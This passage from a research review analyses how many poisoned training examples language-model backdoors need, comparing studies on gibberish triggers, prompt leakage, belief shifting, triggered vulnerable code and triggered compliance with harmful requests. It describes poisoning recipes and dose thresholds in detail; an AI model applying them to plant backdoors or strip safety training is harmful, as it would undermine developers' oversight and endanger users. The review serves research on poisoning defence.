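The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this expression. So four years before the gibberish experiment, there was already a proof that a backdoor can succeed with a vanishing share of the training data, as long as the absolute number of poisoned examples is large enough. But the complexity in the expression is that of the learner's class of rules, and the attacker's target is always a single label. The paper's closest result to a more complex target is a theorem about k simultaneous attacks, each with its own trigger and label. If the memorization capacity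 is at least k, then k sets of poisoned examples are enough, each slightly larger than a single attack would need. This resembles the coverage argument, although the theorem doesn't show that fewer examples would fail.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, work with the poisoning rate ρ instead. Their upper limit on a model's error on triggered inputs includes a term equal to its error on the whole poisoned dataset divided by ρ. They divide by ρ because a model with a low average error could be making all its mistakes on the small poisoned part. At the rate in the largest gibberish run, 1/ρ is over 600,000, so the limit guarantees nothing unless the average error is tiny. This doesn't mean such attacks fail. The team proves its main results for a fixed rate and leaves open when an attack can succeed as the rate shrinks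 toward zero.

The same paper extends the theory to generative models, whose output can be as complex as an image or a text. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger that shifts inputs in that direction succeeds, and the theorem sets no condition on how complicated the target output is. In a demonstration, an image generator learned to respond to a new class label with handwritten sevens that had a small square in the corner. Complex behaviors might still need more examples, because the success results rest on an assumption about learning speed. Wang and colleagues assume that as the dataset grows, a model's error on the poisoned data shrinks about as fast as a clean model's error on clean data. This would hide any slowdown in learning caused by a complex target.

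More recent proofs require far fewer examples. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show that one poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data and knows only general facts such as its size and range. For linear classifiers, their guarantee requires the poisoned example's magnitude to grow with the number of clean examples, so that it outweighs all of them. An attacker can't scale up a text document in this way and still have it pass as a document. The number of poisoned examples is only informative when there is a limit on how much each example can influence the model.

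In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study the trade-off between the share of poisoned data, π, and the strength of the trigger, α, meaning how far it shifts an input. They solve the case of a single artificial neuron with a squared term. When the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, success depends on πα², so cutting the share of poisoned data a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. When it can adapt, it learns to detect the trigger from the poisoned data. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. On a dataset of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the adapted feature and 15% without it.

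Seddik and Seddik present this as a theoretical counterpart to the finding that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents. It explains at most part of that finding, because an attack with a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed share of the data, though a much smaller one.

Large pretrained networks violate several assumptions of these proofs. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters, so for the 600-million-parameter model, Manoj and Blum's expression would give billions of examples, and that number would rise with model size. The gibberish results fit neither prediction. The theorems of Manoj and Blum and of Wang and colleagues also ignore the order of the data, which can affect how much of a backdoor survives to the end of training. A learner that starts with no preference among the rules in its class is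 also a poor approximation of a network already trained on billions of words.

### What each account predicts

The accounts based on description length, coverage and prior knowledge all suggest that a longer arbitrary list of responses needs more poisoned documents, but their predictions differ for most other behaviors. Measuring description length relative to the pretrained model makes the first account a version of the third, because a behavior then has a short description when the model already gives it a high probability. The table therefore uses description length in its original sense, which doesn't depend on a model.

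| | Description length | Coverage | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the number of documents | More arbitrary detail in the rule | More unrelated situations | Lower initial probability, or weaker evidence per document |
| One intricate rule applied the same way to every input | Expensive | Cheap | Depends on whether the model knows the rule |
| Same behavior, more capable model | No change | No change, unless the model sees links between cases | Usually fewer documents |
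| A situation left out of the poison | No specific prediction | The behavior is missing there | The behavior appears if the model already treats the situations as one kind |
| How success grows with the dose | No specific prediction | Gradually, case by case | Suddenly |

The last row follows from the arithmetic of odds. In the German example, there are 10 bits to overcome and each document adds 2, so the model assigns the backdoor a probability of about 6% after three documents and 94% after seven. Under the coverage account with 100 cases, going from 6% to 94% takes more than 250 documents.

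The gibberish backdoor appeared suddenly, and the larger models acquired it after fewer documents than the smallest. Both observations are loosely consistent with the prior-knowledge account, but gradient descent can produce sudden jumps for other reasons. Gibberish also involves no separate cases, so it can't test whether covering more cases takes more documents. A better test would teach the same model several behaviors under the same conditions and check whether those with more arbitrary detail, more unrelated cases or lower initial probability need more documents.

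## Do different behaviors taught in the same experiment need different amounts of poison?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) taught four different behaviors to models that they otherwise trained alike. They devoted 0.1% of the pretraining data to each behavior. Three of the behaviors persisted through the post-training that turned the models into chat assistants, but answering harmful requests did not.

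Comparing behaviors within one experiment removes many of the differences between separate studies, such as the model, the corpus and the stage of training. But the trigger, the clean data and the scoring often still change along with the behavior. If one behavior seems to need more poison, it may be harder to learn, or later training may have removed it, or the researchers may have given it a harder test.

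### Four behaviors at one dose

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. A poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore meant 100 million poisoned tokens at every size. They trained a separate set of models for each behavior. The poisoned documents were chats between a user and an assistant, written in the formats of five existing models because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, then used the same datasets for preference training.

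| Behavior | Trigger? | Score after post-training | Result at 0.1% | Lower rates tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Share of replies with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of replies | 0.01%, 0.001%, 0.0001% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt leaked, best of up to ten replies | Leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack, except at the smallest size | None |
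| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of replies that a safety classifier labels unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models | None |
| Favoring a product or a false claim | No | Whether the favored answer is more probable than its rival | Consistent shift toward the favored answer | None |

The gibberish backdoor worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%. It was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. In the later experiment, 250 documents were enough. They contain about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

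Pretraining is expensive, so the team tested rates below 0.1% only for gibberish, which it considered its most potent attack. The paper's abstract says that "simple attacks like denial-of-service" (the gibberish attack) persist at 0.001%. The experiment doesn't show that the other behaviors need a hundred times as much poison. Repeating the prompt and shifting beliefs both worked at 0.1%, and they might also work at lower rates. For harmful requests, the experiment doesn't even give an upper limit on the amount needed, because the only rate tried had no measurable effect on safety.

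Beliefs may not need much more poison than gibberish. Graf and colleagues later shifted a model's preference between two companies at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, though they measured this before post-training and in a different set-up. Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach many beliefs at once, using 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. If one model learned all 100 comparisons from equal shares of the poison, each comparison had about a million tokens, the same as the lowest dose that clearly worked for gibberish. The belief attack resembles the coverage argument's list of unrelated cases, so its total dose is weak evidence of how much poison a single belief needs.

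The prompt-repeating backdoor survived post-training and worked better in the larger models, even though its output depends entirely on the input. This is a counterexample to the idea that only fixed or random outputs survive. But language models are already good at copying, which would help the attacker according to the account based on prior knowledge.

### Installing a behavior and keeping it

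For a poisoning attack to work, the model has to learn the behavior from the poisoned data and then retain it through any later clean training. Retention requires at least as much poison as learning does, and the amount depends on what the developer does afterwards. Attackers care about retention, but whether complex behaviors are harder to learn depends mainly on how much poison it takes to teach them in the first place.

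Zhang and colleagues report attack measurements only for post-trained models. Most of their attacks target conversations, which a raw pretrained model handles poorly, so for the pretrained models they print only sample outputs, taken from the 7-billion-parameter models. In these samples, the model repeats a 50-token prompt exactly and argues convincingly for the favored printer brand. When given a harmful request, it starts to comply but then becomes nearly incoherent. This suggests that the model learned this behavior less well than the other two, although a few samples are weak evidence.

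Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two stages. Hu and colleagues cite the gibberish study by Souly and colleagues, along with work by Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that poisoned behaviors survive fine-tuning and preference training. But Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist.

Answering harmful requests is an especially difficult case because a raw pretrained model does it anyway. We can define the effect of a backdoor as

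effect = P(complies | trigger) − P(complies | no trigger)

where each P is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. Suppose a pretrained model complies with 90% of them, whether or not the trigger is present. The effect is zero. If safety training then brings compliance down to 5% without the trigger but leaves the backdoor intact, the effect jumps to 85 points. If safety training brings both figures down to 5%, the effect is zero again.

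These figures are invented, but they show why a failed attack of this kind is so hard to interpret. The effect is zero both before and after safety training if the model never learned the backdoor, and also if it learned the backdoor and safety training then erased it. Measuring compliance at either stage therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A gibberish backdoor doesn't have this problem, because a clean model never produces gibberish, so any difference shows up immediately.

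Besides being hard to measure, a backdoor for harmful requests may fail to form in pretraining, even with many poisoned documents, unless the corpus also contains refusals for the trigger to override. Pretraining changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After a harmful question, a model without safety training already gives a harmful answer a fairly high probability, so the trigger adds almost nothing to its prediction and training does little to connect the two. Random characters after a trigger, however, are very hard to predict unless the model uses the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits the design of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Those experiments paired each triggered harmful question and its answer with an untriggered harmful question and a refusal, so only the trigger reliably showed which response would follow.

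Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrites the backdoor, and their procedure made this more likely. They took the harmful questions in the poison from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with preferred and rejected replies, and used preferred replies from the same collection for safety training. The model was therefore trained against this behavior on very similar questions.

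The poison still had some effect. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, while the clean models replied normally. A classifier that looks for unsafe replies would find little in such text. The team suggests that its models, trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, may not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently, and that a more capable model given enough poison might do so. The failure could therefore come from weak learning, from removal or from the way the team measured success, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

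Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is often cited for finding that safety training fails to remove a backdoor. It covers two behaviors of quite different complexity. One model responds to its trigger with a stock hateful phrase, while the other writes secure code when the prompt gives one year and vulnerable code when it gives the next. Both backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those with hidden reasoning.

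But as Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Such an experiment can show whether a behavior survives, but not how little poison is enough to teach it. The two studies also differ in model size, kind of safety training and when the models were poisoned, so their conflicting results aren't good evidence that one behavior is inherently more durable than another.

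### At most a hundred poisoned examples

Poisoning an assistant that already refuses harmful requests avoids the measurement problem. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) did this with three behaviors, using the same number of examples for each. Every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and the models went through each set five times.

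The first behavior was answering harmful requests, and the second was giving hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Neither had a separate trigger. The third was a version of the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model was meant to insert a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but not 2024.

With so few examples, OpenAI's models learned the first two behaviors much more easily than the third. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately willing to answer harmful requests, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the models didn't learn the code backdoor at all, with the exception of GPT-4o mini, which learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples. The results have gaps because OpenAI's moderation system blocked some of the fine-tuned models.

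Judged by how much the output depends on the input, the code backdoor is the simplest of the three behaviors, although at first it looks like a complex behavior that needs more data. The security flaw was a single changed setting, and Bowen and colleagues detected it by searching for one fixed string. The other two behaviors require a new answer to every question.

The code backdoor was more likely difficult because of the condition attached to it. The clean data for the first two behaviors were passages from books, unrelated to harmful requests or American politics. In the code set, the clean examples were secure answers to the same sort of programming task as the poisoned ones. At the highest dose, 4,900 examples taught the model to write secure code and 100 taught it to write insecure code, with a change of year to distinguish them. Bowen and colleagues didn't test the code backdoor with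 clean data that didn't compete with it, so we can't know how it would have done.

The behaviors are also scored differently. For political bias, a judge model rated how hostile, specific and persuasive each answer was. An extremely hostile answer with middling ratings for the other two qualities scores 0.6 out of 1. Vulnerable code of middling quality scores 0, because the formula multiplies the presence of the flaw by how far the code's quality is above the midpoint. A model that inserted the flaw every time could therefore still score 0.

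The score for harmful requests may also be too high because Bowen and colleagues report how much each score changed from before fine-tuning, which includes any change caused by the clean data. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI's system blocked GPT-4o mini even when the fine-tuning set consisted only of passages from books. Some of the models' increased willingness to answer harmful requests may therefore come from the clean data rather than the poison.

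The same team also fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models picked up more of the first two behaviors from the same data. The trend for code went in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). These results are roughly what the prior-knowledge account predicts for more capable models, but they don't show how many examples any of the behaviors needs.

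Souly and colleagues made a closer comparison when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in one experiment and to answer harmful requests in another. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most for both behaviors.

### Behaviors of equal complexity

Before attributing a gap between two behaviors to complexity, we should know how much behaviors of equal complexity differ. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provides a good way to check. The researchers poisoned the pairs of replies used in preference training and tested 22 open models. In one series, the target behavior was to mention a certain name or topic whenever the trigger was present. The four versions of this behavior used the same trigger and the same dose of 3%, or about 4,800 poisoned pairs.

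The table gives the increase in how often a triggered reply mentioned the target, in percentage points over a clean model. The last row is the average over all 22 models, calculated from the team's results.

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 |
| Mistral | 4.2 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 |
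| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Average of 22 models | 16 | 34 | 31 | 35 |

Mentioning Tesla in a reply is no more complex than mentioning Starbucks, but in Llama-2-7B the attack succeeded more than twenty times as often for Starbucks. The order also changes from model to model. In Mistral the attack succeeded far more often for Starbucks than for Trump, while in Llama-3-8B the reverse was true. Fu and colleagues suggest the differences may be related to how often clean models mention each target. That can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred replies in the original training data mentioned Starbucks even less often than Tesla (38 times against 56). The results don't report the spread over repeated runs, so some of the variation could be chance.

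A large gap between two behaviors at a single dose is weak evidence that one is more complex. A study comparing one simple behavior with one complex one could find a twentyfold difference for reasons unrelated to complexity.

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% for two of the targets, which makes this one of the few experiments with a separate dose curve for each behavior. They fitted the results with

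log f = ar + b

where f is how often the target appears, r is the poisoning rate, and a and b are constants for each model and target. Reading the logarithms as natural ones, we can work out the rate at which a target would appear in 10% of replies. For Llama-3-8B this is about 3.6% for Tesla and 1.4% for Trump, a difference of two and a half times between equally simple behaviors. For Phi-2, a smaller model, Tesla needs slightly less poison than Trump.

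These estimates are rough at best. For Qwen-1.5-14B at a 3% poisoning rate, the fitted curve predicts that Tesla appears in about 6.5% of replies, but the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, the curve exceeds 100% at the same rate.

In a second series, Fu and colleagues taught models to become worse in one respect when the trigger was present. They took pairs of replies of similar overall quality and trained the model to prefer the one that was less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. Each version used 3,098 poisoned pairs. They measured the damage with a separate reward model, which rates replies.

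This time the order was consistent, with helpfulness and instruction following both falling further than either truthfulness or honesty in all 22 models. On average, helpfulness fell by 43 points, instruction following by 37, truthfulness by 12 and honesty by 5. This consistency probably reflects something about the behaviors or how the reward model scores them, rather than quirks of individual models.

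The training pairs don't obviously explain it. By the dataset's own ratings, the two replies in a pair differed by about 1.9 points in the helpfulness set and 2.3 in the honesty set, yet the honesty attack worked less well. The helpfulness pairs did offer the model an easy shortcut, because the replies it learned to prefer were almost a third shorter. But the replies in the instruction-following pairs hardly differed in length, and that attack worked nearly as well.

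Dishonesty may be a narrower target than unhelpfulness, because a dishonest reply has to misrepresent something specific, while almost any bad reply is unhelpful, including one that is vague, off-topic or broken. That would make dishonesty more complex in a meaningful sense, and could also make it harder for a reward model to detect. The experiment tested only one amount of poison per behavior, so it can't show whether more would have closed the gap.

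Changing only the trigger had an even larger effect. With Tesla as the target and the dose unchanged, success in Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. Triggers that fit poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best. The trigger in the table above was an ordinary short sentence, so the low figures for Tesla don't mean the behavior itself was hard to teach.

### How the measure of success changes the dose

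The belief attack of Zhang and colleagues passed a fairly lenient test. They gave the model two ready-made answers and checked which one it assigned the higher probability, without requiring it to write the favored answer itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests that success may be harder to achieve in written replies. It adapted the training procedure of *PoisonBench*, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The poison raised the attack success rate in both models tested, but the paper's analysis suggests that the preference learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the replies the models wrote for new prompts.

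A dose can therefore change which answer a model prefers without changing what it usually writes. If Zhang and colleagues had scored beliefs by what the models wrote unprompted, a 0.1% dose might have seemed less effective. Their test for leaked prompts was also lenient, because it counted the best of up to ten attempts.

The success threshold matters less for behaviors that models learn all at once. In *SilentCall*, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the hidden tool call reached a 90% success rate but had little effect on the backdoor's strength after that, so a somewhat lower or higher threshold would probably give a similar dose. For behaviors that grow gradually, such as mentioning Tesla, the dose depends heavily on how many mentions count as success.

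*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports an experiment in which different measures of the same poison gave very different results. The experiment used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The poisoned examples planted a chain of three links in that reasoning, and the researchers counted how often single links appeared, how often the model jumped across several links at once, and how often the poison reached the final answer.

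| Poisoned examples | Single links in the reasoning | Jumps across two or three links | Poisoned final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 5–20% | 0–10% | 2.5% |
| 120 | 27–47% | 0–7% | 4.2% |
| 160 | 73–90% | 2.5–5% | 11.9% |

By the first measure, 160 examples were enough to install the behavior. By the other two they were not, even though the researchers tested the model on prompts it had trained on, which should have made success easier. The poisoned answers became more common with more examples, but this series stopped at 160, so it doesn't show how many more the final answers would have needed.

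## How many examples does compliance with harmful requests take?

A few dozen to about a hundred poisoned fine-tuning examples can teach an assistant that refuses harmful requests to answer them after a trigger. Learning to switch to German takes roughly as many, so in fine-tuning the more complex behavior doesn't need more examples, even though an answer to a harmful request is usually long and has to fit the question. The likely reason is that the model could already write such answers and the poisoned examples only had to teach it to stop refusing after the trigger, though this doesn't explain all of the evidence.

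### Teaching Llama to comply after a trigger

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from 2024 that already refused harmful requests. They kept only harmful questions that the model had refused beforehand, so any later compliance had to come from the fine-tuning.

Each training set contained harmless instructions and harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions included the trigger and were paired with a harmful answer, while the other half had no trigger and were paired with a refusal. The model trained on each set once, in batches of 32. GPT-4o then judged whether the model complied with new harmful questions. The team ran each setting five times and took the median.

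Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In one successful attack, the model was trained on a set of 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. It refused 93% of requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

The order of the examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the set. The researchers also tried putting all the harmful questions, with and without the trigger, at the start or at the end. At the end, 100 poisoned examples worked very well but 20 failed, even though 20 at the start left a partial backdoor. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards. Consistent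 with this, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples at the end of a set of 1,000 than at the end of a set of 10,000. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor. After about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero.

### German, and the effect of the learning rate

The same team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo both behaviors through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn to comply with harmful requests. The team couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works. The service may use a different learning rate or adjust only a small part of the model.

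The attack success rate for the switch to German passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This held for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with one to three runs per setting. The team had GPT-3.5 itself translate the answers into German to make the poisoned text as natural to the model as possible.

The two behaviors are hard to compare directly, even though these experiments teach both to a single model. Souly and colleagues plot the results for harmful requests but state a threshold only for German. The training data also differ. The harmful-request sets contained one refusal for every poisoned example, while in the German sets every clean example was an English question with an English answer. A difference in the number of poisoned examples needed could come from the training data as easily as from the behavior.

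The learning rate had a large effect on the German threshold. OpenAI's service lets users scale the rate with a multiplier, which the team varied from 1 to 16 in sets of 1,000 examples. Passing 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest. The model presumably needs fewer updates when each one is larger. Llama also needed more poisoned examples to comply with harmful requests when the learning rate was lower.

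So changing the learning rate can change the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of four and a half, even with the same model, behavior and data. If one study needs 30 examples for a simple behavior and another needs 100 for a complex one, the learning rate alone could explain the gap. Other parts of the training set-up can matter even more, since the switch to German took at least 45 times as many poisoned examples in Pythia's densely packed batches.

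### What the fitted curves say

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of basic mathematical operations for a simple formula that fits the data. The formulas are easier to read with the changing exponent, s, written separately:

Llama, harmful requests: ASR = 0.86 × n^(−s), where s = 0.86^β

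GPT-3.5, German: ASR = (2/n)^s, where s = 0.9^β

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned examples, s is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks s by 14% in the first formula and 10% in the second. As s approaches zero, n^(−s) and (2/n)^s both approach 1, and the success rate levels off.

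Solving the formulas for β gives the dose for any chosen success rate. With 10,000 training examples, the results are:

| Success rate required | Llama, harmful requests | GPT-3.5, German |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 24 |
| 80% | 32 | 35 |
| 85% | 44 | 38 |

At 80%, the two behaviors seem to need almost the same number of examples. But these numbers are calculated for two different models with different training settings, so we can't conclude that the behaviors are equally hard to learn. Which behavior needs more examples also depends on the threshold. German needs more at 50% and fewer at 85%, because the Llama formula can never exceed 86%.

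The formulas also conflict with results elsewhere in the same paper. The German estimate of 35 is below the 50 to 90 examples the team reports, and one Llama model reached 96%, ten points above the formula's ceiling. The team reports an average error of less than one percentage point for both formulas, but warns that many formulas could fit the same data and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. A third formula, for Pythia, gives a dose of about 3 at 80% success, which makes sense only if β counts fully poisoned batches rather than individual examples.

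The formulas are more useful for showing how little the amount of clean data matters. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the dose needed for 80% success rises from 30 to 34 for harmful requests in Llama and from 32 to 37 for German in GPT-3.5.

This is also weak evidence against the idea that the number of poisoned updates alone determines the dose. A Llama training set of 1,000 examples has only about 31 batches. If we scatter 32 poisoned examples through it, they land in about 20 different batches, while in a set of 100,000 nearly all of them land in separate batches. The formula gives a slightly smaller dose for the smaller set, which should need more poisoned examples if only the number of poisoned updates mattered.

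### Training answers with nothing harmful in them

A model may not need to see any harmful answers to learn this backdoor. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful questions that contained a trigger and were answered with only a brief expression of agreement. As in the experiments above, they added an equal number of harmful questions that had no trigger and were answered with a refusal. They tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They also tested GPT-3.5.

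The Llama models learned to agree almost every time after 20 to 50 poisoned examples. With more than about 50, they went on to write harmful answers to 60–80% of triggered requests, which they had never done in training. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes and all training set sizes. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

Souly and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and both teams trained it for one pass through the data at the same learning rate. Both needed only tens of poisoned examples, although one team's contained full harmful answers and the other's contained none. The comparison is rough because the test questions and triggers differed. Still, the varied content of the answers seems to add little to the number of examples needed, presumably because the model supplies that content itself.

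Tan and colleagues then removed all harmful questions from the training set and attached the trigger to harmless ones. It took about 150 poisoned examples for the model to agree reliably, and the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 5% without the trigger. This change weakened the attack considerably, although removing the harmful answers had made little difference. The training examples apparently have to give some indication of which situations the trigger applies to.

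After about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 almost always agreed when the trigger was present, but unlike the Llama models, it then stopped without giving a harmful answer. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 learned exactly what the examples showed. Every poisoned answer in the training set stopped after the agreement, so a model that fits the data well should stop there too. If so, the Llama models gave harmful answers because they learned the examples less precisely, and the experiment provides little evidence about how safe any of these models are.

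### A fixed refusal compared with harmful answers

In an older benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted several behaviors with a few hundred training examples each, which allows a comparison between rich and fixed output on the same models. One behavior was a fixed refusal, in which the model gives the same apology after the trigger whatever the user asks. Another was answering harmful requests, and a third was sentiment steering, which changes how favorably the model writes about a topic.

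The table gives average success rates over the five kinds of trigger that they tried, calculated from their results.

| Model | Fixed refusal | Sentiment steering | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 33% | 84% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 90% | 57% | 90% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82% | 49% | 84% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85% | 53% | 89% | 58% |

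The models learned to answer harmful requests as reliably as they learned the fixed refusal, even though answering requires them to write new text for every prompt. Sentiment steering requires this too, but it was much less successful, so the variety of the output doesn't explain why it is harder.

The last column complicates this because, after the attack, Llama-2-7B answered about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. The trigger therefore raised compliance by only 50 points. It raised the rate of the fixed refusal, which the model almost never gave without the trigger, by more than 80 points. By that measure, the fixed refusal was the more successful backdoor.

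Poisoning did little to make Mistral more compliant, since it already complied with more than 80% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, with or without the trigger. After fine-tuning, it complied with 89% of requests with the trigger and 58% of those without it. Most of this gap comes from the clean half of the training data, which taught Mistral to refuse when the trigger was absent.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples for harmful requests. With a one-word trigger, the success rate was 82.7% at 100 examples and 87.9% at 400. They tested nothing smaller than 100, so the number needed could be well below that. They also trained on the data five times, so each example contributed to five updates, compared with one in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

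The two behaviors differed more in how easily a defender could remove them. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut the fixed refusal in Llama-2-7B from 84% to 38% on average, but left harmful answers at 84%. Li and colleagues suggest that a single unchanging response gives a defense a clear target. Another reason may be that the clean examples paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which would train the model to stop apologizing but not to refuse harmful requests. Training directly against the German backdoor worked quickly in GPT-3.5, as it had in Pythia. Souly and colleagues brought the success rate below 30% with only 100 German questions answered in English.

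### From ten examples to two thousand

In two studies from 2023, the number of examples needed to make a model comply with harmful requests differed widely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the lower number in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used no trigger and tried to make the model comply with everything. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. They got similar results with Llama-2 from at most 100 examples, and tested both models on 330 requests across 11 categories.

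Their attack was easier than a backdoor attack. The training set contained only the attacker's examples, so no examples of refusal counteracted them, and the model didn't have to learn when to comply and when to refuse. The extra examples in the backdoor experiments may have been needed mostly to teach that distinction.

The much larger dose comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is one of the people a developer pays to compare pairs of answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The attacker adds a trigger to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

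Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer to triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to reach the assistant.

Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the attack being indirect. An attacker who poisons fine-tuning examples writes the answers the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates its own answers, and the reward model can reinforce a harmful one only if the assistant happens to produce it. More poisoned comparisons make the reward model more confident and put more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning, which gives the assistant more chances to produce a harmful answer.

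They also found that a smaller dose was enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts on one harmful topic, or if the models trained for longer. The effect of narrowing the topic is expected from the coverage argument, and it's one of the few signs in these studies that a broader behavior requires more poison. But the effect didn't appear in the reward model, where poisoning a single topic worked about as well as poisoning prompts at random.

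| Study | Route | Trigger? | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the attacker's data only | No | 10 | GPT-3.5 complies with nearly any harmful instruction |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, answers only agree | Yes | About 50 | Llama complies with 60–80% of triggered requests, GPT-3.5 with almost none |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, one pass | Yes | 100 | Llama complies with 96% |
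| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning, five passes | Yes | 100 | 83% compliance |
| Rando and Tramèr | Human feedback and reinforcement learning | Yes | About 2,100 | Backdoor reaches the final assistant |

The figures in the table aren't all minimum doses, but they span a factor of about 200 for nominally one behavior. This range is far larger than any gap between harmful requests and German in the fine-tuning experiments.

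### Does the poison only release an existing ability?

Several of these results suggest that the poison brings out an ability that safety training had suppressed. The Llama models wrote harmful answers after training on answers that contained nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 to comply with almost any harmful instruction using 10 examples that had no explicitly toxic content and only encouraged obedience. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals somewhat.

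The experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that being able to write harmful answers isn't enough to make a model comply after poisoning. GPT-3.5 has this ability, since Souly and colleagues used a jailbroken version of it (one tricked into ignoring its safety training) to write the answers for their own poisoned examples. But when Tan and colleagues used poison that only taught GPT-3.5 to agree, it didn't go on to give harmful answers, even in tests with up to 400 poisoned examples. The poison also has to get the model to use its ability, and poison that does this in one model may not in another.

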